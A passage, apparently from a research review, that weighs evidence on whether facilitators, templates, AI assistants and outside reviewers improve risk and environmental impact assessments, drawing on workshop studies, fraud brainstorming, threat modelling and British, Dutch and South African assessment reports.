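Govers and colleagues saw a clear advantage for the structured methods, but the appendix supports this only for Empathy Mapping. Teams using that method wrote somewhat more risks than the free-form teams, and better ones. They wrote almost the same number of mitigations (66 against 65), but raters thought theirs were more effective (3.81 against 3.56). The Futures Wheel teams wrote 111 risks, far more than any other group, but the risks became less plausible with each ring. A facilitator who keeps asking for more risks would probably get a similar result.

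The ranking changed on the kidney system. Empathy Mapping produced 54 risks with an average severity of 3.30, while Futures Wheel produced 34, and those in its first ring averaged 3.95. A template that works well for one product may therefore be a poor choice for another. The kidney workshops had no free-form team for comparison, so they did not test whether structure helped.

#### More confident, and more comfortable with the product

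After the chatbot workshops, participants who had used the assistant felt more confident about carrying out a risk assessment than those who hadn't (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5). They also felt less anxious (1.77 against 2.47) and more in control. Confidence on the kidney system was low both with the assistant (1.77) and without it (2.00).

Govers and colleagues treat the rise in confidence as a benefit, and it may be one if it keeps people engaged in a tedious job, but they did not check whether the confident participants were better assessors. The assisted participants also became more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97), although their teams had just listed more risks, and more severe ones. Their teams had also listed more mitigations, which could partly justify this willingness. But the company and its chatbot were fictional, so none of those mitigations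 had been adopted. If help with an assessment makes developers feel that they have dealt with the risks they wrote down, they could make worse decisions despite having a better list.

All these results rest on very few teams. Each combination of product, method and assistant had a single team, so one unusually talkative group could shift a whole column. The statistical tests use many ratings (880 for the chatbot, with five raters for each of 176 risks), but these describe the output of only six teams, three with the assistant and three without. Six teams can be divided into two such groups in 20 ways, so even if all three assisted teams had beaten all three others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

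### An earlier classroom study of templates

Templates made people more worried in a classroom study from March 2023. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students at an American university assess an imaginary AI system that could hold realistic video conversations. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and representatives of the users. Half the teams assessed the system as a general-purpose product, and the rest assessed it as a tool for interviewing job applicants. Each team spent part of an 80-minute class filling in one of three real templates, from Microsoft, the Canadian Treasury Board or the US Chief Information Officers Council.

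Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and excitement fell slightly. Half the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. Some named kinds of harm that nobody in the class had listed beforehand, including job losses. More students also suggested ways to reduce the harms.

The new concerns students listed depended on the form they used. Five students added stereotyping, and all five had used the Microsoft template, which asks about it. Only the American template had a question about children, and several students who used it became concerned about them. One student who had used the Canadian form complained that it had no question about accessibility or about which groups the system might harm most. A question on a form can lead students to list a risk, but they may have worried less about risks their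 form left out.

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and had no team without a template, so the students might have changed their views simply by discussing the product for an hour. They also didn't compare teams with and without a facilitator. Some students named the lack of oversight as a weakness of the process, and others weren't sure they had answered the questions properly. These comments are a reason to test a facilitator, but they don't show that one would have improved the answers.

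### What a facilitator could do in a risk workshop

In many companies, staff meet in risk workshops to agree how likely a known risk is. A facilitator usually runs the meeting and decides who speaks next, and a manager makes the final judgement. *Talking about the likelihood of risks* (Harten, Meyer and Bellora-Bienengräber, 2022) studied these choices in a computer simulation with no human participants, so each rating could be compared with the correct one.

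Their simulated workshop has nine participants and one risk, say that a new product will fail. Whether the risk is high or low depends on 27 pieces of information, which belong to nine issues in three broader domains. Each participant starts with only some of the information and may not know that certain issues exist. In each round one participant shares something. The listeners don't simply accept it, but take a weighted average:

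new belief = weight × speaker's belief + (1 − weight) × old belief

The weight differs between listeners, depending for instance on how well they follow the argument. In the runs below, the discussion stopped once the group's average rating had barely changed for ten rounds, and the manager then followed the majority. The simulated facilitator only influenced who spoke next.

| Who gets priority to speak | Correct, all risks | Correct, high risks | Correct, low risks |
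|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random order) | 78.3% | 80.9% | 75.3% |
| Those who think the risk is high | 88.9% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| Those who disagree most with the group | 79.5% | 91.2% | 64.1% |
| Senior people | 75.2% | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| Those closest to the group's view | 75.9% | 70.9% | 82.7% |

Letting worried participants speak first improved the ratings of both high and low risks and barely lengthened the meetings, from an average of 33.5 rounds to 33.8. Giving priority to dissenters helped identify slightly more of the high risks, but only by raising many false alarms.

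When the group stopped mattered even more for high risks. If it stopped at its first consensus, after about eight rounds, it rated 97.2% of the low risks correctly but only 57.7% of the high ones. In the longer discussions with a random speaking order, it rated 75.3% of the low risks and 80.9% of the high ones correctly. Overall accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 78.3%, so it doesn't show how much the results changed for each risk level.

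Participants quickly agree at first that the risk is low, because most of the information in the simulation points to a low likelihood and they don't know how much they are missing. As they learn which issues exist, they notice the gaps in their information and start to rate the risk too high, until somebody supplies the missing facts. A facilitator who ends a meeting as soon as everyone agrees may therefore end it while the group still underrates a serious risk.

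It is uncertain how far this applies to real people. Alarming information is rare in the model, so the worried participants probably hold the few facts that matter, whereas worried people in a real meeting may just be anxious by temperament. The simulated participants also never hide what they know to protect a project. And because the workshop starts with a risk already identified, the simulation can inform severity ratings, or at least the likelihood part of them, but not whether the group finds all the risks. I think hearing worried people first is easy to try and worth testing, but I would attribute the ten-point gain to the model's assumptions.

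An American auditing standard, SAS No. 99, requires audit teams to brainstorm about how a client might commit fraud. *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment* reports an experiment in which auditors first worked alone and then met as teams. The meetings reduced the total number of ideas, as research on group brainstorming predicts, but the teams ended up with more good ideas about fraud than the individuals had brought, including some that came up only in the discussion. The auditors also rated the fraud risk higher after meeting.

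A meeting can add something to a risk assessment even when the team loses ideas overall, perhaps because auditors can build on each other's knowledge of a client. But the study compared auditors before and after they met. To credit a facilitator with such gains, a study would have to show that facilitated teams do better than teams that meet without one.

Lynch, Murthy and Engle (2009), in *Fraud Brainstorming Using Computer-Mediated Communication*, studied both facilitation and the way teams communicated. Later researchers took up the finding that teams that brainstormed by computer produced more relevant fraud risks than teams that met face to face. Teams may therefore be able to get some of the benefits of a good facilitator, such as everyone having a turn, by using a shared screen without an outsider.

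*A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010) described the largest experiment of this kind, a randomised trial with 2,614 auditors in real audit teams. The paper has since been retracted, so its results can't be used, even if an older review of brainstorming methods cites them.

A facilitator can also push a team in the wrong direction. *Facilitator influence in group support systems* (Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft, 1998) described a paradox in which a facilitator must influence a group to help it, but that influence also changes what the group concludes. Facilitators may have their own agendas or bias the result unintentionally, so strict neutrality may be unrealistic. In a risk assessment, even the choice of which item to question first could affect which items the team keeps. Experiments would therefore need several facilitators to separate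 the effect of facilitation from the effect of one person's habits and opinions.

### How many threats teams find on their own

Computer security researchers have come closest to measuring the right things. In threat modelling, a team studies a system's design and lists the ways an attacker could harm it. In their STRIDE study, Scandariato and colleagues measured correctness, completeness and the number of valid threats the 57 students found per hour. The hourly rate would be useful in a study of facilitation, since a facilitator takes up the team's time as well as their own. If a facilitated team finds a quarter more threats but needs twice as many hours, it might have done better working alone for the same time.

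These studies have mostly compared one method with another. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), for example, tested two versions of the same checklist method. In the industrial case study that sorted threats by priority, teams tried two techniques that differed in when they considered how serious the threats were. Those who considered seriousness early found twice as many high-priority threats, while those who left it until last found more medium- and low-priority ones. The two techniques were about equally productive overall, so a change in procedure can direct a team towards the most important risks without making its list longer.

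STRIDE also seems hard to use without help. According to *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), researchers who followed its use in a company with five agile software projects identified 21 challenges. A facilitator who knows the method could presumably remove some of them. But that would show the value of training in STRIDE, which a company could also give its own staff.

### The missing trial

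None of these experiments randomly assigned real project teams to a facilitated or an unaided impact assessment. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, and there is no practical obstacle to running one. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors shows that researchers can randomise arrangements of this kind in the field.

The size of such a trial can be estimated. Suppose that teams working alone find half the real risks on average, as the participants in the experiment on security design flaws did, and that completeness varies between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented but plausible figure). The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives:

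teams per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 10)² ≈ 35

An experiment comparing four conditions (blank forms, a well-worded prompt, an expert on call and a facilitator) would need about 140 teams. By the same formula, a study with three teams per condition, like the chatbot workshops, could reliably detect only an improvement of about 34 points, from 50% to 84%. Failing to find a smaller improvement would be very weak evidence that none exists.

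A smaller trial would have every team write a list alone first. Half the teams would then go through their list with a facilitator, while the other half would get the same extra time and a written challenge to find more risks. The researchers would compare only what each team added or struck out, so differences in the teams' initial ability would matter less. If the changes in completeness had a standard deviation of 8 points, about ten teams in each half would be enough. But this design would only test a facilitator who arrives after the first list, so researchers would still need the larger trial to learn whether an outsider widens a team's search from the start.

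## Scored environmental reports and who wrote them

Unlike the experiments, environmental assessment offers a large number of real reports written by people with something at stake. Drayson (2012) reports in *An evaluation of ecological impact assessment in England* that more than 10,000 British projects had gone through an environmental impact assessment by 2011. Some developers wrote their own reports and others hired consultants, so researchers can grade the reports and compare the two groups. But the developers chose who wrote the reports, and those who hired consultants may also have run bigger projects or cared more about the result.

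### How researchers grade a report

Many studies use a review package that Raymond Colley first developed in 1989. *Reviewing the Quality of Environmental Statements and Environmental Appraisals* (Lee, Colley and colleagues, 1999) updated it. The reviewer first grades how well the report performs narrow tasks, from A (well performed) to F (very unsatisfactory). Those grades inform a judgement on each broader category, then on four areas, and finally on the whole report. The four areas are the description of the project and its surroundings; the identification and evaluation of key impacts; alternatives and mitigation; and the communication of results. Reviewing a 50-page report takes about three hours. Lee and colleagues advise that two people grade each report independently and then try to resolve their differences.

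They chose letters to discourage reviewers from averaging numbers. A report with good maps and a clear summary shouldn't pass on its average if it overlooks the project's main impact. Anifowose, Lawler and colleagues (2016), however, gave the letters numerical equivalents when they graded 19 reports on Nigerian oil and gas projects in *A systematic quality assessment of Environmental Impact Statements*. They also added a review area on decommissioning, since abandoned oil facilities had caused serious pollution in Nigeria.

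Most studies convert the letter grades to a pass rate, counting A, B and C as satisfactory. The package defines C as "just satisfactory" and D as "just unsatisfactory", so a small difference in judgement can decide whether a report passes. A report can also pass overall despite being weak in the area that matters most for risk findings. According to *An overview of UK practice to date*, a chapter of the 1999 textbook *Introduction to Environmental Impact Assessment*, Lee and Dancey found 60% of 83 reports satisfactory in describing the project and its setting, but only 36% in identifying the key impacts.

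Another method replaces the overall judgement with a count. Atkinson and colleagues devised the Biodiversity Assessment Index for American reports in 2000, and Drayson, Wood and Thompson, in *Assessing the quality of the ecological component of English Environmental Statements*, adapted it for England:

score = (A + 0.5B) ÷ C

Here A is the number of questions that a chapter answers fully, B the number it answers partly, and C the number relevant to the project. If 40 of the 47 questions on the English checklist are relevant, and a chapter answers 12 fully and 14 partly, its score is (12 + 7) ÷ 40 = 0.475.

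Dividing by all 47 questions would have given a score of 0.404. The chapter would then have lost marks for, say, not stating the limitations of a survey that nobody did because the site was in the middle of a city. Drayson and colleagues let C vary to avoid this.

A chapter with 38 partial answers and no full ones would also score 0.475, although it might be much less useful to a planner. The questions carry equal weight, so stating the size of the site adds as much to the score as stating how significant the impacts are.

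### The ecology chapters of 112 English reports

Drayson and colleagues scored the ecology chapters of 112 reports that developers had submitted between 2000 and 2011. They used 47 questions drawn from the EU directive and from guidelines published in 2006 by the British professional institute for ecologists. All the projects had received planning permission, so the authorities had approved them despite any gaps in the chapters.

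The mean score was below 0.5. In 19 cases the developer's report did not give the size of the project, which the law requires. Most chapters did not state the significance of every impact they identified, so an authority may know that a project will affect bats and a pond without knowing whether either effect is serious.

The researchers tested 13 factors that might predict the scores. Ten were significantly related to them when tested one at a time, and three remained in the final model: whether the authors said they had used the 2006 guidelines, what kind of consultancy led the work, and how long the chapter was. Chapters that cited the guidelines scored 0.039 higher, and those led by a multidisciplinary consultancy scored 0.027 higher than those led by a specialist ecology firm.

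These differences are small. If all 47 questions are relevant, one more full answer adds 0.021 to the score. Reports that cited the guidelines therefore scored higher by the equivalent of nearly two full answers, and reports from multidisciplinary firms by the equivalent of little more than one. Length was a much stronger predictor, accounting on its own for 35.8% of the variation in scores.

The guidelines are a form of prompt, but their effect may look larger than it is. Some of the 47 questions came from the guidelines, so consultants who followed them were partly working from the scoring criteria. The chapters that didn't cite the guidelines also included all those written before 2006, when practice was less developed. Scoring only the questions that came from the directive would be a fairer test. But some consultants may have used the guidelines without saying so, which would make the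 effect look too small.

More surprisingly, chapters led by specialist firms were less complete than those led by multidisciplinary firms, which cover many environmental subjects. Multidisciplinary firms led 86 of the 108 chapters with identifiable authors, and specialist firms led 22. Drayson and colleagues doubt that inexperience explains the difference, because many specialists had worked for multidisciplinary firms before setting up on their own.

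They suggest that internal review is the reason. In a multidisciplinary firm, senior ecologists and the coordinator of the whole report check the chapter. A small specialist firm has fewer people who could notice a gap.

This is plausible, particularly for a score based on a checklist, since a second reader can often spot a missing answer without knowing the site. But the researchers recorded the type of firm, not who had reviewed each draft. Multidisciplinary firms may also have better templates or bigger budgets. Specialists contributed to many of the chapters that multidisciplinary firms led, which makes the comparison less clear. Consultancy type also explains only a small share of the variation, which the paper reports as 1.5%, though its own test statistic implies about 5%.

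If internal review does explain the gap, the benefit came from the author's own colleagues. The Dutch review commission brings in outside readers. *Progressing quality control in environmental impact assessment beyond legislative compliance*, by Bond, Fischer and Fothergill, evaluated another way to check quality, the British quality mark, which is a voluntary certification scheme. The English scores can't show how much an independent reader would add to a good internal review.

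A low score doesn't always mean poor work. Chapters for London boroughs scored lower than those for district councils, but several of the London chapters concerned small, heavily built-up sites where serious harm to wildlife was very unlikely. Drayson and colleagues thought the consultants had probably considered much of the usual information unnecessary.

### Developers' own reports and consultants' reports

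Consultancies led all 108 of the English chapters with identifiable authors, so those scores compare different kinds of outsiders. To find reports that developers wrote themselves, one has to go back to the first years of EIA in Britain.

Lee and Brown, in *Quality control in environmental assessment* (1992), graded 83 British reports from 1988 to 1991. In a study for the British environment department, Glasson, Therivel and colleagues compared 25 reports from before 1991 with 25 later ones on matching projects. They drew on this study in *EIA-Learning from Experience* (1997). The textbook breaks down both sets of results by who wrote the reports.

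| Study | Reports | Developer in-house | Consultants | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Brown | 83 | 17% satisfactory | 57% satisfactory | Not given |
| Glasson and colleagues | 50 | Average D/E | Average C/D | Average B/C |

In Lee and Brown's sample, a consultant's report was more than three times as likely to pass as a developer's. In the matched study, consultants averaged a full letter grade higher than developers, although their average of C/D was still borderline.

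These large differences don't measure facilitation, because a consultant usually writes the report instead of questioning the developer's staff while they write it. Reports that developers and consultants produced together come closer to facilitation, and they had the best average. The developer's engineers know the project and the consultants know what an assessment should contain, so each could fill gaps that the other left. But "together" might mean anything from a series of working meetings to a consultant adding a chapter that the engineers wrote. Developers who hired consultants and stayed involved may also have been the ones who cared most about the report.

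#### Bigger projects

Large projects tend to have better reports, and their developers can more easily afford consultants. Lee and Brown found that 20% of reports on small projects were satisfactory, against 35% for medium ones and 50–65% for large and very large ones. If all the in-house reports had covered small projects and all the consultants' reports had covered large ones, project size alone could account for the whole gap in quality between the two groups.

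A less extreme division of projects by size would explain much less of the gap. Suppose that 60% of in-house reports concerned small projects, 30% medium and 10% large, and that consultants' reports were split 20%, 30% and 50%. With a pass rate of 57.5% for large projects, we would expect 28% of in-house reports and 43% of consultants' reports to pass, a gap of 15 points compared with the actual 40. In the matched study, the pass rate rose only from 50% for small projects to 64% for large ones, so size could explain less of the difference there.

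#### More practice

Developers' experience is a stronger rival explanation. Lee and Brown found 27% of in-house reports satisfactory when the developer had submitted at least one before, and 8% when the developer had not. Since the overall in-house rate was 17%, a little under half of the in-house reports must have come from developers with some experience. If all of them had, the in-house rate would have been 27%, and the gap would have shrunk from 40 points to 30.

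However, one earlier report is not much practice, and many consultants had written several. Lee and Dancey found that 68% of reports were satisfactory if their authors had written at least four before, compared with 24% for first-time authors. This 44-point gap is as large as the one between consultants and developers. According to the textbook, about half of consultants with experience of five or fewer reports produced satisfactory work, compared with about 85% of those with eight or more.

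Barker and Wood's *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries* (1999) reports that, in a wider sample, the share of satisfactory reports rose from 50% in 1990–1991 to 71% in 1994–1996. Drayson quotes them as considering experience "the single most important variable" in explaining quality, and the type of consultancy a significant but minor one.

Much of the consultants' advantage may therefore have come from practice, which a developer's own team could also get by writing enough reports. A company that builds one quarry every 20 years can't do that, so hiring a consultant is the practical way for it to get an experienced author.

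Timing could also account for some of the gap. The pass rate in Lee and Brown's sample rose from 34% in 1988–1989 to 60% in 1990–1991. If in-house reports were more common at the start, they would look worse because everyone was still learning. The textbook gives the results for size, experience and authorship separately, so they don't show how large the consultants' advantage would be among equally experienced authors working on similar projects in the same year.

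#### Assessing a project one will also approve

British local authorities sometimes assess their own projects and then decide whether to permit them. In the matched study, authorities' reports on their own projects averaged D/E, while those from independent applicants averaged C/D. An authority that doesn't have to convince an outside decision-maker may well put less effort into its report.

Drayson and colleagues expected to find the same weakness in their later sample, but ecology chapters scored slightly higher for the 33 of 112 projects in which the planning authority was involved, usually as the developer. The researchers suggested that authorities may have wanted to avoid accusations of bias or a challenge in the High Court. The difference only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049), and the researchers had tested a dozen other factors, so it could be due to chance. If the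 difference is real, people who assess their own projects may do better when they expect others to challenge their work.

### How far graders agree

All these comparisons depend on the people who gave the grades. Lee and colleagues reported substantial agreement between reviewers who used their package, particularly on the broader grades. In the English study, one person scored all 112 chapters, then scored the first five again and gave the same answer more than 95% of the time. That is good evidence that the scorer was consistent, but a second person might have been stricter throughout.

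Research in Estonia shows how much the pass rate can depend on the reviewer's strictness. A single reviewer graded 50 randomly selected reports with the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Statement Review Checklist* (2001), which has 144 questions. The reviewer gave 34 reports (68%) a positive grade, but more than half of the 50 were only "just satisfactory". If a stricter reviewer had marked the "just satisfactory" reports one grade lower, at most eight reports (16%) would have passed.

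The Estonian researchers also had 24 officials and consultants grade one report separately and then compared 15 individual assessments of that report with five by groups. The groups were more critical. The researchers suggested that groups have wider expertise and balance out their members' personal views.

Pooling alone could produce this result. As in the model with two assessors, reviewers who miss different things notice more together, so the group would give a lower grade even if no member had become stricter. But the professionals had already graded the report on their own before they met, so the groups were also seeing it for the second time. They graded only one report, and it had no correct grade against which to check whether the groups were more accurate or just harsher.

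The results were less reassuring when Põder and Lukki had 41 students who had just completed a course on EIA grade the same report on an Estonian oil refinery with the Commission's checklist. The students' results varied so much that Põder and Lukki considered checklist reviews fundamentally flawed. Experienced reviewers might have agreed more closely, but many graders in published studies have been researchers or students working from a checklist, not specialists in the project being assessed.

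Grades also vary with the grader's job. In Finland, public officials gave environmental reports slightly but consistently lower grades than consultants did. The textbook describes little agreement in Britain among planners, researchers and the bodies that planners must consult, such as nature agencies. The only consistent pattern was that the consulted bodies were more critical than the planners. A nature agency may look for gaps such as a missing bird survey, while a planner may be satisfied with enough information to make a decision.

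Differences in reviewers' strictness have little effect on comparisons between in-house and consultants' reports if the same people grade all of them, because a harsh reviewer will fail more of both. But these differences make it risky to compare pass rates from different studies, so the Estonian figure of 68% doesn't show that Estonian reports in the 2000s were better than British consultants' reports of around 1990.

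It is a more serious problem if reviewers know who wrote a report. Reviewers who expect consultants to do better may read consultants' reports more generously. Hiding the authors' names would help, but reviewers may still recognise consultants' reports by their layout and style. Some of the British planning officers in Glasson and colleagues' study judged reports partly by the firm's reputation.

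### Good reports and accurate predictions

Even graders who agreed perfectly would mostly be measuring the information in a report. A chapter that predicts quarry noise will drive away nesting lapwings, and explains how the consultants reached that view, earns the same marks whether the birds leave or stay. A false risk can raise the score if it fills a gap under the right heading, and missing a real risk may not lower it if the consultants wrote enough about other risks under that heading. These scores therefore measure neither completeness nor correctness as defined earlier.

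Predictions are often too vague to check easily against events. *The ecological component of EIA* (Thompson and colleagues, 1997) reviewed British reports from 1988 to 1993 and found that 93% described ecological impacts, but only 9% tried to quantify them and none committed the developer to monitoring. A warning that a road "may disturb local wildlife" is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast that half the lapwings will leave within two years can be checked by counting birds.

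Drayson's thesis took a step towards such a test by following seven developments after they were built. She checked whether the developers had carried out the promised measures to protect or replace habitats, and whether a sample of those measures had worked. The developers had at least partly carried out 84.1% of the measures she could check, but only three of ten measures for grassland and water's-edge habitats had achieved their stated goals.

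Developers were more likely to carry out the promised measures when the ecology chapter had a higher quality score. A clear and complete chapter may give the builders definite instructions and help the authority notice when something is missing. Drayson found no significant link between the score and whether the measures worked. With only ten measures, she could have missed a moderate link, so this is weak evidence that better chapters make no difference to whether measures work.

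She was also testing promised remedies rather than forecasts of damage. A developer can plant the right grass and lose it to poor management even if the original assessment identified every impact correctly. To find out whether consultants predict harm more accurately than developers do, researchers would have to revisit projects assessed by each group. They would need predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and records of the sites' condition before building started.

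## Environmental systems that add outside advice, review or audit

Developers chose who wrote their reports, which weakens the British comparison of authors. National rules offer a different comparison, because a country can bring in an outsider regardless of who writes the report. The Dutch system offers expert advice at the start and an expert review at the end. In Britain, a professional body certifies the consultancies, and in Gujarat, auditors inspect factories that are already running. None of these systems has tested a facilitated team against an unaided one, but they show what happens when outsiders get involved at different stages and are paid by different people.

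### The Dutch commission

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment is an independent body that advises public authorities. For each project it forms a working group from a pool of specialists (about 300 in 2013) who otherwise work at universities, government agencies and consultancies. Nobody involved in the project may join.

The authority deciding on a project can ask for advice on scope before the research begins. This advice was compulsory until 2010, when it became optional. Once the report is finished, a working group visits the site with the developer and the authority, and judges whether the report contains the information needed for the decision. The 2010 rules kept this review compulsory for plans and complex projects.

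If something essential is missing, the authority can ask the commission to wait up to six weeks while the developer supplies it. The authority can also go ahead without it, because the commission's findings are not binding. But Dutch judges often rely on those findings when someone challenges a decision, so an authority that ignores a criticism may face the same criticism in court.

Most reports fail their first review. The figures below come from the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment's 2015, 2016 and 2023 annual reports, its *Advisory reports in the Netherlands* for 2017 and its overview of 2018.

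| Year | Reports with major shortcomings | Share of these resubmitted | Share of resubmitted reports then complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 66% | About half | Not given |
| 2016 | 63% | Just under half | Not given |
| 2017 | 70% | Half | 80% |
| 2018 | 67% | Over half | 80% |
| 2023 | 91% (58 of 64) | 28% (16 of 58) | 38% (6 of 16) |

Of every 100 reports in 2017, 30 were complete at the first review. Authorities had about 35 of the other 70 amended and resubmitted them, and about 28 of those passed, so at least 58 of the 100 ended up complete. About seven failed again, and about 35 were not resubmitted, though some authorities may have had the gaps in those filled without asking for a second review.

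The same calculation for 2023 gives a much worse result. Six reports passed at once and six more after repair, so only 12 of 64 (19%) are known to have ended up complete. The commission described the 2023 figures as comparable with those of previous years, so 2023 was probably not unusual.

It is unclear why the results became worse. Nine assessments in 2023 concerned broad environmental strategies, a fairly new task for municipalities and provinces, and all nine needed more information. But if those nine are among the 64 reports, 49 of the other 55 (89%) were also incomplete. The commission did 60 compulsory reviews in 2023, down from 187 in 2013, and the remaining cases may have been harder. The commission may also have become stricter.

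The last possibility is hard to rule out because the commission that asks for the changes also judges whether they are adequate. An 80% success rate on the second attempt shows that authors can usually supply what a critic has asked for, but it is much weaker evidence that the amended reports covered all the important risks. If the working group overlooked a risk the first time, it would probably overlook it again. A fairer check would have other experts grade both versions without knowing which came first or what the commission had said.

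#### What the reviewers found missing

The commission should seldom find a whole risk missing from a report if outsiders who arrive late can only improve the reasoning and the severity ratings. Its summaries offer mixed evidence for this. Year after year, reports lacked information about effects on Natura 2000 sites (the EU's network of protected nature areas) and about greener alternatives. In 2018 the commission also found gaps on noise, and reports often left out whether a project could be quieter.

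Some of these gaps were probably weak analysis of a risk that the report's writers already knew about. In 2023, 26 reports came with the detailed study that Dutch law requires when a project might harm a protected site, and 12 of them still lacked information about nature. Their writers almost certainly knew that nature was at risk. When a report has nothing on turbine noise, however, the reviewer has found a missing risk. The commission's figures suggest that late review sometimes adds a new risk, but they don't show how often, because the commission does not count the two kinds of gap separately.

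#### Whether early advice helps

Advice on scope is closer to facilitation, since it reaches the authors before they have decided what to study. In 2023 the commission gave such advice 50 times, and every time it recommended investigating more than the draft plan proposed. It does not report how many of the extra topics turned out to matter, so the advice might make the reports more complete, or mostly just longer.

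The advice also tells the authors what the commission will focus on in its later review. Consultants who studied the system for the Dutch government in 2012 found that authorities had asked for advice on scope in two thirds of the cases they examined, although it was no longer compulsory. Some authorities saw the advice as a way to reduce the risk of a bad review. A report that follows the advice may score better partly because its authors knew in advance what the commission would focus on.

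Comparing the review results of reports that had early advice with those that didn't would help test whether the advice worked. The commission's annual figures don't separate the two groups, but they do limit how large the benefit could have been. Only six of the 64 reports reviewed in 2023 were complete, so if half of the 64 had received early advice, at least 26 of those 32 (81%) would still have lacked essential information. The advice might still have made the gaps smaller.

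A simple comparison could also mislead, because authorities choose whether to ask for advice. They have had to pay for the commission's advice since mid-2014, and a consultancy found that the fees deterred many municipalities. The number of advisory reports for municipalities fell from 102 in 2017 to 68 in 2018. The comparison will overstate the value of early advice if the authorities that still ask are the wealthier ones, and understate it if they ask mainly about difficult projects.

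The commission's work abroad is much more like facilitation, because it coaches governments through assessments of whole sectors or regions. In Senegal it coached a long assessment of the oil and gas sector. In Benin it began coaching an assessment of the Lac Nokoué area in 2021, and in 2023 it led the meeting at which ministries and other organisations adopted a plan. People involved in both projects spoke well of the commission, and those in Benin particularly valued its neutrality. But this is the commission's account of its own work, and neither project had an uncoached counterpart for comparison. The praise therefore doesn't show whether coaching helped participants find more risks.

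### Dutch and Danish practitioners

Denmark had no such commission, and for a long time its system was also unusual because the authority, rather than the developer, wrote the environmental report. Members of the public checked its quality, mainly by lodging complaints.

Researchers surveyed and interviewed people who worked on environmental assessments in both countries. They found that a country's quality controls were poorly related to how good or effective practitioners considered its assessments, even though specialists had called the Dutch system the "Rolls Royce" of environmental assessment. Only practitioners' views on scope, meaning whether reports covered the right things, were strongly related to the controls.

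That exception fits the idea that early guidance affects what a team looks for. But it doesn't show that the commission's advice was the cause, because Dutch law had also made public participation part of scoping and required authors to describe alternatives.

The weak relation with overall quality is harder to interpret. Practitioners who overlooked a risk will not mark the report down for missing it. Their standards may also differ. A Dutch consultant whose last three reports came back with a list of gaps could easily become a harsher judge than a Danish official whose work no expert panel has examined. Review could then improve reports without changing practitioners' opinion of them. Practitioners and reviewers may also look for different things in a report, as British planners and nature agencies do.

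Denmark may also have had good substitutes for expert review. *Theorising EIA effectiveness*, which drew on a national survey and expert interviews, suggested that giving the authority a larger role may make assessments more effective when that role suits the authority's interests. It also concluded that a powerful complaints system increased the public's influence, which may have kept officials careful even without a commission.

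With only two countries, nobody can separate the effect of expert review from these other differences. The comparison is a reason to doubt that late review greatly improves an assessment, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

Denmark later offered a better way to compare officials and developers as authors. A reform planned for 2016 made developers responsible for the reports, as in most of the EU. The two studies described here looked at the old system. Researchers could have graders who don't know the dates score Danish reports from before and after the change, which would compare the two kinds of author within one country. They would also have to account for the EU's amended directive, due to take effect by May 2017, which required developers to use competent experts. That requirement might have improved Danish reports even if developers were worse authors than officials.

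### Specialists who come in only once

Outside advice may also come at the wrong time. In *Explanations for the quality of biodiversity inputs to Environmental Impact Assessments*, Swanepoel, Retief and colleagues graded 26 specialist reports on plants and animals, written by six consultancies, in an exceptionally biodiverse region of South Africa. They graded the reports from A to F using 51 criteria in 11 areas, then showed the specialists their grades and asked for an explanation.

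The specialists were good at describing what lived on the site. On that part, 62% of the reports earned an A and none fell below C. The specialists did much worse on the parts that depended on knowing the project. Prediction and assessment of impacts was unsatisfactory in 69% of the reports, and consideration of alternatives in 92%.

The specialists blamed much of this on timing. Some had to write before the developer had settled the details, so they could describe only the usual effects of a housing estate or a pipeline. Others joined after the developer had chosen a final design, so they had no alternatives to compare. The specialists proposed that the lead consultant send them the final project description so they could update their findings. Swanepoel and colleagues likewise recommended involving specialists at several stages.

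It is plausible that repeated involvement works better, but the researchers did not compare specialists who came in repeatedly with specialists who came in once. The idea comes from the specialists' explanation of their own low grades, and people in that position may prefer to blame the schedule. In other answers, several said they thought that monitoring, alternatives or measures to manage the damage were somebody else's job, although the guidelines gave biodiversity specialists a part in all three. This is a different problem, and more meetings would not help much if specialists still misunderstood their role.

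Reports tended to score better when the specialist had worked from well-defined terms of reference, which the consultant in charge draws up during scoping. This supports early guidance, but Swanepoel and colleagues give no figure for the difference, and a consultant who writes clear instructions probably runs a better assessment in other ways too. Even so, clear instructions take little effort to write and might achieve part of what repeated visits would.

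### A quality mark for consultancies

IEMA launched the EIA Quality Mark in April 2011 to improve the firms that write the reports in Britain. Consultancies volunteer for regular checks, in which interviewers ask managers and junior staff how the firm trains people and controls quality. A reviewer from an independent panel also examines a randomly chosen report that the firm completed in the past two years, and a second if the first raises concerns. A firm that does badly must submit an improvement plan or may lose the mark. By the summer of 2016 the scheme had 56 members, which together carried out at least a third of British assessments.

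The panel sees a report only after the developer has submitted it, so its comments can at best improve later assessments. The scheme might work by strengthening checks inside the firm. Drayson and colleagues thought such checks could explain why larger consultancies wrote better ecology chapters.

Bond and colleagues evaluated the scheme and found modest improvement over the years, with a slight decline in some areas. Reports seemed to comply better with the law and cover their scope more completely, but the trends were too uneven to attribute to the mark. Explanations of how the assessment had influenced the project's design did not improve.

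Part of the modest improvement may come from how the scheme works. If IEMA removes weak firms, the average rises even if no firm has improved. Some firms failed one year, submitted a plan and passed the next, but this could be chance, because a firm whose reports pass four times out of five will usually pass after a failure, with or without a plan.

The reviewers also check whether a report justifies its methods, but they are usually not specialists who could tell whether those methods were right. A firm could therefore keep the mark while its noise forecasts were consistently too low. The data came from IEMA, which earns fees from the scheme and employed one of the evaluation's three authors. Bond and colleagues acknowledged the problem with the data but still considered the mark a useful model for countries that don't want to pay for a central review body. It may well be one, but their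 figures don't show that outside certification makes risk findings more complete.

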